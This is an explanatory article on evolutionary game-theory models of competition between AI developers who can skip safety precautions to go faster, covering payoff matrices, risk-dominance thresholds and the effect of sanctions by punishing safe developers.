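# Rewards, sanctions and voluntary commitments in evolutionary models of AI races

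## How does the basic model of an AI safety race work?

Evolutionary models of AI races are mathematical models in which developers compete to be first to build some valuable AI system and can go faster by skipping safety precautions. They use evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price began in 1973 with a mathematical account of contests between animals. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have since used the method to study human behaviour, especially where people copy whoever is doing well. An AI race model consists of a small game with seven numbers and a rule for how players change their behaviour. It contains no neural networks or data from AI companies. Researchers vary the numbers to see whether developers end up taking precautions, then repeat the process with a regulator, a reward or an agreement added.

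This family of models started with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Tom Lenaerts applied for it together, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The grant was for $224,747 (Future of Life Institute, *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race*, 2023), and the project ran from November 2018 to July 2021, according to Teesside University, where Han works. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, January 2019) laid out a research agenda with a first sketch of the race. Later that year, the three researchers and Francisco C. Santos released the full model in a preprint, *To regulate or not*. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the revised version, *To Regulate or Not*, in 2020.

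In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an earlier model, "Racing to the precipice", in which the prospect of a very powerful first AI tempts each team to skimp on safety. Han and colleagues objected that it leaves out time, since no team adapts its strategy as the race goes on, and that it does not examine rewards or punishments. They turned to modelling because they had little data on how AI developers trade safety for speed. Their argument depends less than one might expect on whether an AI race is really under way, because developers who think they are in a race will behave as if they are. *To Regulate or Not* bases this point on the Thomas theorem, the sociological idea that a belief can become real through its consequences.

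### One race between two developers

Two developers compete for supremacy in some domain. In the January 2019 sketch, they race to build artificial general intelligence. Later versions leave the domain open, so it could be something as ordinary as self-driving cars.

In each round of the race, every developer picks one of two actions. SAFE means following the safety precautions, which costs c and moves the developer forward one step. UNSAFE means skipping them, which costs nothing and moves the developer forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. A developer needs W rounds to finish if it always plays SAFE and W/s rounds if it always plays UNSAFE. W is an average because, as Han (2023) explains in *Evolutionary game theory*, chance decides after each round whether the race needs another one, so no developer knows beforehand which round will be the last. If the chance of another round is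 99%, the average race lasts 100 rounds.

The two developers earn money in two ways. In each round, they split a benefit b from the market for intermediate AI products in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first also wins a prize B, which is far larger than b. If they finish together, they share the prize.

But playing UNSAFE carries two risks. In each round, there is a probability p_fo that someone discovers the developer has skipped its precautions, in which case customers refuse its product and it earns nothing for that round. A developer that has played UNSAFE throughout also has a probability p_r of suffering a setback and losing everything it gained in the race. This second risk is proportional to the share of rounds played UNSAFE, so it is p_r/2 for a developer that took precautions half the time and zero for one that always took them. In the basic version, a setback hurts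 only the developer that caused it.

Game theorists collect rules like these in a payoff matrix. Each cell below gives what a developer earns in one round, before any prize or setback, when it plays the action on the left and its rival plays the action at the top.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c |
| **UNSAFE** | (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 |

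Two SAFE developers split the market evenly and both pay for precautions. When a SAFE developer meets an UNSAFE one, the SAFE developer is slower and gets the smaller share, b/(s + 1), unless its rival is caught, in which case it gets the whole market. In the bottom-right cell, where both developers are UNSAFE, each earns half the market if neither is caught, all of it if only its rival is caught, and nothing if it is caught itself.

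Han and colleagues set b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5 in their main examples. If nobody ever checks, two SAFE developers earn 1 each per round. If one of them switches to UNSAFE, it takes 60% of the market at no cost and earns 2.4, leaving its rival with 0.6. If both switch, they earn 2 each. UNSAFE therefore pays better in a single round whatever the rival does. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of language models playing a version of this race, also starts from this feature. Two UNSAFE developers earn more than two SAFE ones because precautions have a cost and bring no benefit until the setback is taken into account. Detection can change which choice pays better. At p_fo = 0.5, a developer facing an UNSAFE rival earns 1.8 by playing SAFE and 1.5 by playing UNSAFE.

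### Adding the prize

Suppose each developer either always plays SAFE (the strategy AS) or always plays UNSAFE (AU). The researchers divide each developer's total earnings from the race by the number of rounds. In the next table, "round income" stands for the matching cell of the previous table.

| | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| **AS** | B/(2W) + round income | round income only |
| **AU** | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + round income) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + round income) |

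The factor s appears in the bottom row because a developer that finishes in W/s rounds spreads the same prize over fewer rounds. The factor 1 − p_r is that developer's chance of avoiding a setback.

Take W = 100 and B = 10,000, again the values from the preprint, and a setback risk of 0.6. Counting the prize alone:

- Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and take 5,000 each, which is 50 per round.
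- A lone unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes all 10,000, which is 150 per round. It keeps this only 40% of the time, so it averages 60. Its safe rival gets 0.
- Two unsafe developers would get 75 each per round, and after the setback risk they average 30.

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by going unsafe, whether the other is safe (60 against 50) or unsafe (30 against 0), but if both go unsafe, each gets 30 instead of the 50 they would get if both were safe. Including round income changes these payoffs little. With p_fo at 0.5, two safe developers get 51 each, a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets 1.8, an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 60.5, and two unsafe developers get 30.6 each. Detection also has little effect, because a developer caught skipping precautions loses a round of sales but keeps its speed,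 its lead and its claim to the prize. Even if inspectors caught every violation in every round, a lone unsafe developer would still average 60. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher rule, under which detection removes the round benefit in all later rounds, and found that the results for short races stayed the same.

The formulas divide prize money by the number of rounds, which affects the results more than it might seem to. Over a whole race, two unsafe developers can never expect to win more than two safe ones, because they split the same prize and sometimes lose it. At a setback risk of 0.2, unsafe developers expect 4,000 each and safe ones 5,000. But unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time, so they average 60 per round, compared with 50 for safe ones. The model therefore treats an early finish as valuable in itself, which is reasonable if a developer can move straight on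 to another race, but harder to defend if this race is the only one that counts.

The other modelling choice is that nobody gets the prize if a lone unsafe developer suffers a setback. This happens in 60 races out of 100. The unsafe developer loses everything, and the safe rival keeps only its round income. If the safe rival could carry on and finish, it would average 60 per round from the prize instead of 0, twice what an unsafe developer gets against an unsafe rival. Leaving the prize unclaimed makes sense if a disaster ruins the field for everyone, and the 2019 agenda raised the concern that neglecting safety could lead the public to reject AI altogether. It makes less sense if other companies can continue after one fails.

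### How strategies spread

Up to this point nothing has evolved. The evolutionary part begins with a population of developers, 100 in most of the published examples, each with a strategy. Every developer races against the others, two at a time, and its average payoff becomes its score. From time to time a developer compares its score with that of another and decides whether to copy that developer's strategy. The probability that it does so follows the Fermi rule, which borrows its shape from a formula in physics:

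probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's score − own score)))

The selection intensity, β, sets how strongly scores influence whether one developer copies another. At β = 0, a developer copies the other with probability 0.5, whatever their scores. As β grows, developers copy the better performer more reliably. In the example above, a single AU developer among 99 AS developers averages 60, while the others average about 49.5. At β = 0.1, the value in the preprint's main figures, an AS developer that compares itself with the AU developer copies it with probability 0.74.

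Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, without copying anyone. The researchers assume that this happens so rarely that the population always settles back into uniformity before the next experiment. At any moment, then, at most two strategies are present, the old one and a single challenger, and the question is how likely the challenger is to take over completely. That likelihood is its fixation probability, ρ. For a population of 100,

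ρ = 1 / (1 + q₁ + q₁q₂ + … + q₁q₂⋯q₉₉), with qⱼ = e^(−β × D(j)),

where D(j) is the challengers' lead in average score when there are j of them. If scores did not matter, every q would equal 1 and a lone challenger would take over 1% of the time, as in a fair lottery among 100 tickets. In the worked example, counting the prize alone, the formula gives an AU challenger about a 65% chance of converting an entirely safe population. A safe challenger's chance of converting an unsafe population is a decimal point followed by more than 80 zeros.

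The researchers use these probabilities to compute the stationary distribution, which is the fraction of time the population spends in each uniform state over a very long run. With the numbers above, the population spends almost all of its time in the state where everyone is unsafe. When the researchers say that a strategy "dominates" or that evolution "selects" it, this is usually what they mean.

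There is a shortcut for telling which of two strategies has the better prospects. AS is risk-dominant against AU if

(AS against AS) + (AS against AU) > (AU against AS) + (AU against AU).

Put differently, AS has to earn more than AU in a population split evenly between the two. In a large population this settles which of them is more likely to invade the other, at any selection intensity. Here the sums are 50 + 0 on the safe side and 60 + 30 on the unsafe side, so AU is risk-dominant by a wide margin. (Had the safe developer inherited the prize after its rival's setback, the sums would have been 110 and 90, and safety would have won.)

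The risk-dominance test is more useful in less lopsided cases. At a setback risk of 0.9, an unsafe developer averages only 15 against a safe rival and 7.5 against an unsafe one, while two safe developers still average 50. Each strategy now earns more than the other when nearly everyone uses it. A lone safe developer in an unsafe population still earns less than its neighbours, and safe developers come out ahead only once there are 19 of them in the population of 100. The safe strategy has to reach that number by chance, but the unsafe strategy would have to spread by chance to more than 80 developers in a safe population before it earned more. The safe strategy is therefore risk-dominant, by 50 to 22.5, and the population spends most of its time there. The preprint's calculations agree, with AU dominating at a setback risk of 0.6 and safe strategies at 0.9. The next section calculates the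 threshold between them.

### What "evolution" means here

The model uses terms from biology to describe developers imitating one another, which Han and his co-authors call social learning. "Fitness" is a developer's payoff, and a higher payoff attracts more imitators. A "mutation" is a developer trying a different strategy at random.

Han and colleagues assumed that developers copy those who are doing well, because they wanted to follow how teams adapt over time and which behaviour emerges. Classical game theory instead assumes fully rational players, each working out its best response to every other. To copy, developers need to see who is doing well, but they need not know the setback risk or work out how their rivals are reasoning. The copying process also helps when more than one outcome is stable. At a setback risk of 0.9, a population of safe developers and a population of unsafe ones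 are both stable, in the sense that nobody gains by switching alone. Assuming rationality alone does not determine which of the two to expect, but modelling the copying process gives a quantitative prediction.

Scores are averages over complete races against the whole population, so players learn between races and never during one. This suits an industry where many firms compete for many separate markets and can look back on who won. It is less suited to a single contest among a few laboratories, which cannot observe dozens of finished races before deciding how careful to be.

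### Why copying a rival's last move does not rescue safety

A conditionally safe developer (CS) plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move in every later round. Game theorists call this behaviour tit-for-tat, or direct reciprocity, and have shown many times that it can sustain cooperation when the same players meet repeatedly.

Suppose that in an ordinary repeated dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 3. Two reciprocators earn 2 each in every round. A defector who meets a reciprocator gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the reciprocator stops cooperating. Over 100 rounds, the defector averages 0.03 per round, compared with 2 for a reciprocator paired with another reciprocator. The reciprocator who meets the defector loses 1 once. Cooperating at the start therefore risks little, and retaliation removes nearly all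 of the gain the defector hoped for.

In a short race, meaning one in which the prize per round, B/W, far exceeds the round benefit b, both halves of this argument fail. When CS meets AU, AU advances 1.5 steps in the first round and CS advances 1. From the second round on, both play UNSAFE and advance 1.5 steps per round, so CS stays half a step behind and AU takes the entire prize of 10,000. Han and colleagues write that reciprocal strategies lose here "because of being nice initially".

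Retaliation, meanwhile, has almost nothing to take away. It can affect only the unsafe developer's round income, which is tiny next to the prize. With the example's numbers and p_fo = 0.5, AU averages 60.5 against a rival that never retaliates and 60.6 against CS. It actually gains slightly, because an UNSAFE rival sometimes gets caught and leaves it the whole market. CS averages 1.5 against AU, a little less than the 1.8 that AS gets. (The formula charges CS no setback risk for its retaliatory rounds, in keeping with the agenda's rule that a disaster strikes the winner. In a short race this makes no practical difference.)

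CS also does no better than AS on the risk-dominance test. Han and colleagues derived the same condition for both in a short race. At s = 1.5, either one beats AU only if the setback risk exceeds about 0.78. Adding CS to the population left their short-race results unchanged, and the sequel by the same four researchers, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), describes its population with only AS and AU. In a long race, the first round matters less and market income matters more, so reciprocity regains some of its usual effect. For short races, the 2019 agenda concluded that measures to promote safety would have to change the developers' speed.

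A later paper, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), includes another reciprocal strategy, CAS, which opens with UNSAFE and then copies its rival, so it never starts half a step behind an unsafe developer. *Humans Are More Diverse* reconstructs an evolutionary model by Domingos and Han with these four strategies. In that reconstruction, the most common strategy is AU when the maximum setback risk is 10%, CAS at 60% and CS at 90%. Reciprocity survives at 60% but does little for safety, because two CAS developers who meet both open with UNSAFE and then keep copying each other's unsafe choice to the end.

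## When does the race call for intervention?

In these models, there is a case for intervention when developers, by copying whoever does best, end up behaving in a way that earns them all less than they could have earned. Finding these cases means checking whether an all-safe population earns more than an all-unsafe one, and which of the two strategies is more likely to take over. Each check gives a threshold for the setback risk, p_r. Both checks are based only on developers' earnings and leave out harm to anyone outside the race.

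### The two thresholds in a short race

In a short race the prize is so large that round income hardly matters, so it can be left out. Take the prize per round, B/W, as the unit. Two safe developers get 1/2 each. Two unsafe developers get s/2 each if they escape a setback, which is (1 − p_r)s/2 on average. Developers as a group therefore do better safe when

1/2 > (1 − p_r)s/2, or p_r > 1 − 1/s.

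At s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.33, so a developer that moves 50% faster can lose everything a third of the time and still break even.

The risk-dominance test tells us which strategy spreads. A safe developer gets 1/2 against a safe rival and no prize against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer averages (1 − p_r)s against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Safety spreads when

1/2 + 0 > (1 − p_r)s + (1 − p_r)s/2, or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

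At s = 1.5 this gives 0.78. Restoring round income, with b = 4, c = 1 and p_fo = 0.5, leaves the welfare threshold at 0.33 and moves the threshold for spreading to 0.77.

### Three zones

Han and colleagues use these thresholds to divide short races into an innovation zone, a dilemma zone and a compliance zone. The payoffs below count only the prize, with B = 10,000, W = 100 and s = 1.5. They assume that the population has settled on the behaviour that spreads.

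| Zone | Setback risk | Developers earn more if all play | What spreads | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | below 0.33 | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | from 75 at no risk down to 50 |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | SAFE | UNSAFE | from 50 down to 17 |
| Compliance | above 0.78 | SAFE | SAFE | 50 |

A more dangerous technology can leave developers better off, because a high enough risk deters them from cutting corners. At a risk of 0.75, all developers act unsafely and their average payoff is about 19, while at 0.8 they all act safely and it rises to 50.

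Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed only in the dilemma zone. They argue that it would have no effect in the compliance zone, and that in the innovation zone it would hold back unsafe development that gives developers a higher average payoff, which these papers call over-regulation. They do allow for some encouragement outside the dilemma zone when developers are still experimenting and don't reliably copy the best performer.

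Both borders of the dilemma zone depend on choices in the payoff formulas. The innovation zone exists only because the model divides winnings by the number of rounds. If developers compared their total winnings from each race instead, the innovation zone would disappear, and the dilemma zone would run from 0 to 0.67 at any speed.

What happens to the prize after a setback matters just as much. In the formulas, one developer's setback never helps its rival. Suppose instead that setbacks strike independently and a lone survivor takes the whole prize. A safe developer facing an unsafe one then averages p_r, and two unsafe developers average (1 − p_r²)s/2 each. At s = 1.5, developers do better if both are safe when the risk is above 0.58, and safety spreads when it is above 0.59. This change almost removes the dilemma, because a safe developer now gains when an unsafe rival fails. The model's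 case for regulating short races is therefore strongest where one developer's disaster would ruin the prize for everyone.

### Two games inside the dilemma zone

Developers in the dilemma zone face one of two quite different games, though Han and colleagues treat the zone as a single region. A developer whose rival is safe earns 1/2 by staying safe and (1 − p_r)s on average by switching to UNSAFE. Switching earns more if p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 at s = 1.5.

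When the risk is below 0.67, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier example with a risk of 0.6. Each player does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does.

Above a risk of 0.67, a developer no longer gains by being unsafe when its rival is safe. At a risk of 0.7, for example, it gets 50 by staying safe and 45 by switching. Against an unsafe rival, however, it gets 22.5 by being unsafe and nothing by being safe. Each developer therefore does best by matching its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan. In a population of 100, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only if there are at least 83 of them.

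The difference affects how long an intervention has to last. Suppose a regulator gets everyone to play SAFE and then stops enforcing the rules. With the selection intensity used earlier (β = 0.1), a single unsafe developer has about a 65% chance of taking over the population at a risk of 0.6, but only about 1 chance in 700 at a risk of 0.7. The regulator therefore has to keep up the pressure indefinitely in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the stag hunt a temporary push can be mostly enough if it gets more than four fifths of developers to play SAFE. Monitoring would still make sense afterwards, because once an unsafe developer does take over, a safe challenger has practically no chance of reversing it.

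### More competitors

The welfare threshold is the same for more than two developers as it is for two. If all N developers are safe, each gets 1/N of the prize per round. If all are unsafe, each gets (1 − p_r)s/N on average. N cancels, so developers are still better off all being safe when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s.

The threshold at which safety spreads does move. For groups, the risk-dominance test adds up what each strategy earns across every possible mix of safe and unsafe competitors. A safe developer gets a share of the prize only when all N are safe, so its total is 1/N. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it is the only unsafe one, half when there are two, a third when there are three, and so on. Its total is (1 − p_r)s × H_N, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Safety spreads when

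p_r > 1 − 1/(N × s × H_N).

This agrees with the formula in the supplement by Han and colleagues and reduces to the two-developer threshold when N = 2. The boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt also moves, to 1 − 1/(Ns), because a lone unsafe developer now captures a prize that it would otherwise have split N ways. The table gives the values at s = 1.5.

| Developers | All do better safe above | Cutting corners pays against all-safe rivals below | Safety spreads above |
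|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With five developers, the dilemma zone covers setback risks from 0.33 to 0.94. The compliance zone shrinks towards nothing as the number of developers grows, and with ten it covers only risks above 0.98. Han and colleagues write that it disappears, though strictly it never does. Their explanation is that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one developer who skips precautions, and one is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

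### Long races

In a long race, the prize per round is far below the round benefit, so developers earn mostly from sales. Han and colleagues use a million rounds, which makes a prize of 10,000 worth 0.01 per round, compared with a market worth 4 per round.

Two safe developers earn b/2 − c each per round. Two unsafe developers earn (1 − p_fo²)b/2 each before the setback risk, because the market's money goes unclaimed only when inspectors catch both of them. Developers as a group do better safe when

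p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)).

With b = 4 and c = 1, all-safe is better when the setback risk is above 0.5 if nobody ever checks, and above 0.33 if p_fo is 0.5. Once p_fo passes about 0.71, all-safe is better at any setback risk.

The speed advantage s drops out because two equally fast developers split the market evenly, whatever their speed. It can still affect which strategy spreads, because a faster developer takes a larger share of the market from a slower one. At p_fo = 0, increasing s from 1.5 to 3 raises the risk above which AS is risk-dominant from 0.64 to 0.80. The equivalent condition for CS, which opens with SAFE and then copies its rival, does not contain s.

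Detection has a strong effect in a long race, though it hardly matters in a short one. The prize is so small that an unsafe developer caught in every round ends up with almost nothing. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher rule that stops a caught developer's income in later rounds as well. In a long race, this rule has the same effect as catching every violation.

Detection can even work so well that it leaves the developers worse off. In this example, p_fo = 0.5 and the setback risk is 0.2. Each cell gives the average income per round of a developer that always plays the row action against a rival that always plays the column action.

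| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| **UNSAFE** | 0.96 | 1.20 |

SAFE gives a higher payoff than UNSAFE whatever the rival does, so safety spreads and everyone gets 1. Yet everyone would get 1.2 if they all played UNSAFE. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which SAFE takes the role of defection, the selfish choice.

This is because detection mostly moves money from one developer to its rival. Two unsafe developers jointly lose a round's income only when inspectors catch both, which happens a quarter of the time. The threat of detection therefore deters each developer much more than it reduces the pair's income. If the regulator cut p_fo to 0.1, UNSAFE would take over and average income would rise from 1 to 1.58.

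Han and colleagues say that risk-taking should sometimes be promoted in long races, and that less monitoring can raise welfare. They find this reversed dilemma when setback risk is low and detection is intermediate, and when setback risk is intermediate and detection is low. When setback risk is high, they find that average income peaks at an intermediate level of monitoring.

The reversed dilemma in the area with little detection looks doubtful, because it depends on how the model treats CS. Suppose that nobody checks and the setback risk is 0.4. Two unsafe developers average 1.2 each and two safe ones get 1, yet CS spreads in the model. When CS meets AU in a long race, it plays UNSAFE in every round except the first. But the formula applies no setback risk to CS, so CS earns about 2 per round while AU, which behaves almost identically, averages 1.2. If CS carried the same risk as AU, it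 would spread only when p_r passed the welfare threshold, which is exactly the condition produced by Han and colleagues' variant in which a setback also wipes out the rival's earnings. There would then be no reversed dilemma in this area. The example with p_fo = 0.5 would still hold after this correction, since it involves only AS and AU.

Adding competitors pushes the long-race model further towards risk-taking. The market stays the same size while each safe developer pays for its own precautions, so the welfare threshold becomes 1 − (b − Nc)/(b(1 − p_fo)). The detection term differs from the two-developer version because Han and colleagues simplify the group race by assuming inspectors catch either all the unsafe developers or none. With b = 6, c = 1 and no detection, the threshold is 0.33 for two developers and 0.83 for five. If b is less than Nc, an all-safe industry loses money. In a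 market worth 4, for example, five safe developers would each earn 0.8 per round and spend 1 on precautions. In that case, the threshold partly reflects whether the market is big enough to pay for everyone's precautions.

### What a regulator would need to know

Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator has to know both the risk of skipping precautions and the time-scale of the race. They say it is crucial to know whether the race will end early or late, but not exactly when. Mistaking one for the other can reverse the prescription. For example, with a setback risk of 0.4 and a detection probability of 0.3, developers in a short race skip precautions and average 45 when they could have had 50 by being safe, so under the model the regulator should restrain them. In a long race with the same probabilities, they stay safe and earn 1 when they could have averaged 1.09 by being unsafe, so the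 regulator should encourage more risk-taking.

Neither fact is easy to establish early on. Han and colleagues note that experts' estimates of when AI will reach supremacy differ widely between domains and regions. Han (2022) writes in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that the data needed to estimate the risk are usually limited early in a technology's development or deployment. For this reason, he doubts that simple sanctions or rewards can fully solve the problem.

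In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the historian of science David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, people can still change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and expensive to change. Han and colleagues cite this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, as a reason for using models. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

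Knowing the risk would not be enough to control it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that control also takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support, and that the conditions for having these often conflict with those for having good knowledge. Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), he favoured governance that acts early and adapts as evidence comes in.

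The short-race model gives some support to acting before the risk is known. An all-safe population averages 50 at any setback risk. An unsafe one's average falls linearly from 75 at zero risk to about 17 at the edge of the compliance zone, where the risk is 0.78, so its mean over that range is about 46. If a regulator knew only that the race was short and that the risk was equally likely to take any value below 0.78, making all developers safe would leave them slightly better off on average, assuming the intervention cost nothing and worked perfectly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues more broadly for moving early where failures can spread between connected systems, because the harms of delay often multiply, while the burdens of early precautions, such as extra guardrails after worrying interim test results, often only add up.

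Entrenchment also occurs in the race model, even in the compliance zone, where Han and colleagues see no need for regulation. Their claim applies to the very long run. Suppose the setback risk is 0.9 but developers have already settled on UNSAFE, perhaps because nobody recognised the danger in time. A lone safe developer then has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of converting the population at β = 0.1, and about a 1 in 70 chance at β = 0.01, the value in the main figures of *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*. Safe development eventually prevails in both cases, but the more closely developers copy success, the longer an industry that started out unsafe stays unsafe without intervention.

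## When do sanctions reduce unsafe development, and when do they suppress useful innovation?

The most direct way to intervene in a short race is to slow unsafe developers down. Losing a round of sales barely hurts them, as the weak effect of detection showed, but losing speed can make them lose the prize. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, Han and his co-authors add a third strategy to the population, a punishing safe developer (PS) that always plays SAFE. If its rival played UNSAFE in the previous round, PS reduces the rival's speed from s to s − s_β, and in doing so reduces its own speed from 1 to 1 − s_α.

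This slowing represents measures such as reporting a rival's misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to collaborate and share knowledge with it. These measures plausibly hurt the punisher too, since complaints take staff time and a refused partner offers nothing in return. The reduction in speed is the same however often the rival offends. A speed of zero means a developer has stopped making progress, and a negative speed means the sanction destroys work the developer has already done.

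The model makes things easier for the punisher by assuming that PS players always notice unsafe behaviour and that only safe developers can interfere with a rival. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a company might also slow a competitor for bad reasons, for example with a cyberattack, but leave this out.

### When a sanction costs as much as it takes away

Suppose first that the cost and the effect are equal, so both developers lose s_α. The unsafe developer (AU) remains the faster of the two and still wins the prize, but it needs more time. It advances s steps in the first round and s − s_α in each later one, so the race lasts

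r = 1 + (W − s)/(s − s_α) = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α) rounds.

Over those rounds AU averages (1 − p_r)B/r from the prize, and PS gets none of it. When two PS developers meet, there is nobody to punish, and they average B/(2W) each, exactly like two AS developers. Two AU developers average (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) each. PS is therefore risk-dominant against AU when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + B/r), or p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

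The table applies this condition to the usual example (s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000) and counts only the prize.

| Speed each developer loses | PS's speed | AU's speed | Rounds until AU wins | AU's average before setback risk | PS is risk-dominant above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 67 | 150 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 132 | 76 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 198 | 51 | 0.60 |
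| 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 264 | 38 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | never | 0 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the sanction stops both developers, so neither wins the prize. PS is then risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone, because an unsafe developer gains nothing from meeting a punisher. Han and colleagues conclude that when a sanction slows both developers equally, punishers should slow their rivals as much as they can.

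The last term of the formula is misprinted as 2Wr in the preprint. It should be 2W/r, according to the inequality from which the formula is derived. A larger r therefore makes the condition easier to meet, although both the preprint and the published version say that a smaller r does. With 2Wr, the threshold for a speed loss of 0.75 would be above 0.9999, and punishment would almost never spread. The recommendation to punish as hard as possible fits only the corrected formula, because r grows with s_α.

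### Why inefficient punishment can help at all

In most social dilemmas, punishment is useless if it reduces the punisher's payoff as much as the target's. In the earlier example, a cooperator loses 1 and gives its partner 3. If cooperators also lose α to make a defector lose β, the risk-dominance test compares 2 + (−1 − α) for the punishing cooperators with (3 − β) + 0 for the defectors. The cooperators are risk-dominant only if β exceeds α by more than 2. If α and β are equal, they cancel out and the punishment doesn't affect the comparison.

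The speed losses of the sanctioning developer and its target don't cancel out in the race. A safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it gives up only a little round income by slowing down. At a speed loss of 0.75, a safe developer that sanctions (PS) earns about 0 per round from its sales after paying for precautions, compared with 0.6 for one that doesn't (AS). The same sanction cuts the unsafe developer's (AU's) average income from the prize by about 74, before accounting for the setback risk. At a setback risk of 0.7, this lowers the unsafe side of the test from 67.5 to about 45, while the safe side stays at 50.

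The result depends on dividing winnings by the number of rounds. AU wins the same 10,000, with the same setback risk, whether it finishes in 67 rounds or 132. If developers compared their total winnings from each race instead, an equal-cost sanction would have no effect until it was strong enough to stop AU from finishing. So the argument for inefficient punishment is strongest where delay seriously harms a developer, for example because a third company might overtake both. The two-developer model leaves out that possibility.

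### Safe developers that leave the punishing to others

PS can be risk-dominant against AU and still not take over the population, because AS is also present. When everyone is safe, AS and PS behave identically and earn the same, so the population drifts between them by chance. If it drifts to AS, no one punishes unsafe developers, and they can spread again. The population therefore cycles from AS to AU, then to PS, and by chance back to AS.

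In other models of punishment this problem is called second-order free-riding, where players cooperate but leave others to bear the cost of enforcement. Here it can arise even if AS earns no more than PS, as long as AS earns no less when there is nobody to punish.

The share of time the population spends unsafe depends on how quickly it passes through each part of the cycle. Suppose cost and effect are both 1 and the setback risk is 0.7, well above the threshold of 0.60. At β = 0.01, the payoff formulas give a single AU developer about a 1 in 60 chance of taking over a population of AS developers, and a single PS developer a 1 in 100 chance. But once everyone is unsafe, a single PS developer has only about a 1 in 4,700 chance of taking over.

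PS has such poor prospects because, at a cost of 1, a punisher stops making progress. Among unsafe developers, it pays for precautions and sells almost nothing, so it averages about −1 while the others average about 23. Punishers earn more than unsafe developers only when there are at least 42 of them in the population of 100. The population ends up unsafe about 96% of the time, even though PS comfortably passes the risk-dominance test. At a risk of 0.75, the population is unsafe about half of the time, compared with 96% if nobody punishes.

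The thresholds in the table above therefore make equal-cost sanctions look more effective than they are. These sanctions help near the top of the dilemma zone but do little further down. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result at the much higher selection intensity of β = 1. With the cost and effect of punishment both set to 1, unsafe development remains common in a large part of the dilemma zone.

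### When the punisher overtakes its target

To make the population mostly safe throughout the dilemma zone, punishment has to take more speed from the target than it costs the punisher. If the difference is large enough, the punisher becomes the faster developer and wins the race. This happens when

1 − s_α > s − s_β, or s_β − s_α > s − 1,

provided that the punisher is still moving forward and the race is long enough for it to make up the ground lost in the first round.

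Han and colleagues use a cost of 0.3 and an effect of 1 as their main example of efficient punishment. At s = 1.5, the effect exceeds the cost by 0.7, which is more than the unsafe developer's speed advantage of 0.5. After the first round, the unsafe developer is half a step ahead. It then advances 0.5 steps per round while the punisher advances 0.7, so the punisher passes it within three more rounds. The punisher finishes after about 142 rounds and takes the whole prize, which is worth 70 per round. The unsafe developer, which would have needed 198 rounds to finish, earns only its sales income.

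Punishing is now profitable, because a punisher averages 70 from the prize when it meets an unsafe developer and 50 when it meets another safe one. This solves the problem of the lone punisher. At the end of the previous section, a single safe developer had about a 1 in 70 chance of converting an industry that had settled on unsafe development, at a setback risk of 0.9 and β = 0.01. A single punisher with these powers has nearly a 1 in 2 chance.

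It also makes punishment hard to tell apart from sabotage. The punisher gains for the same reason a company would gain from a cyberattack on a competitor, and PS spreads because other developers copy strategies that earn more, whatever the motives of those using them. The model distinguishes punishment from sabotage only by assuming that PS developers never slow a safe rival.

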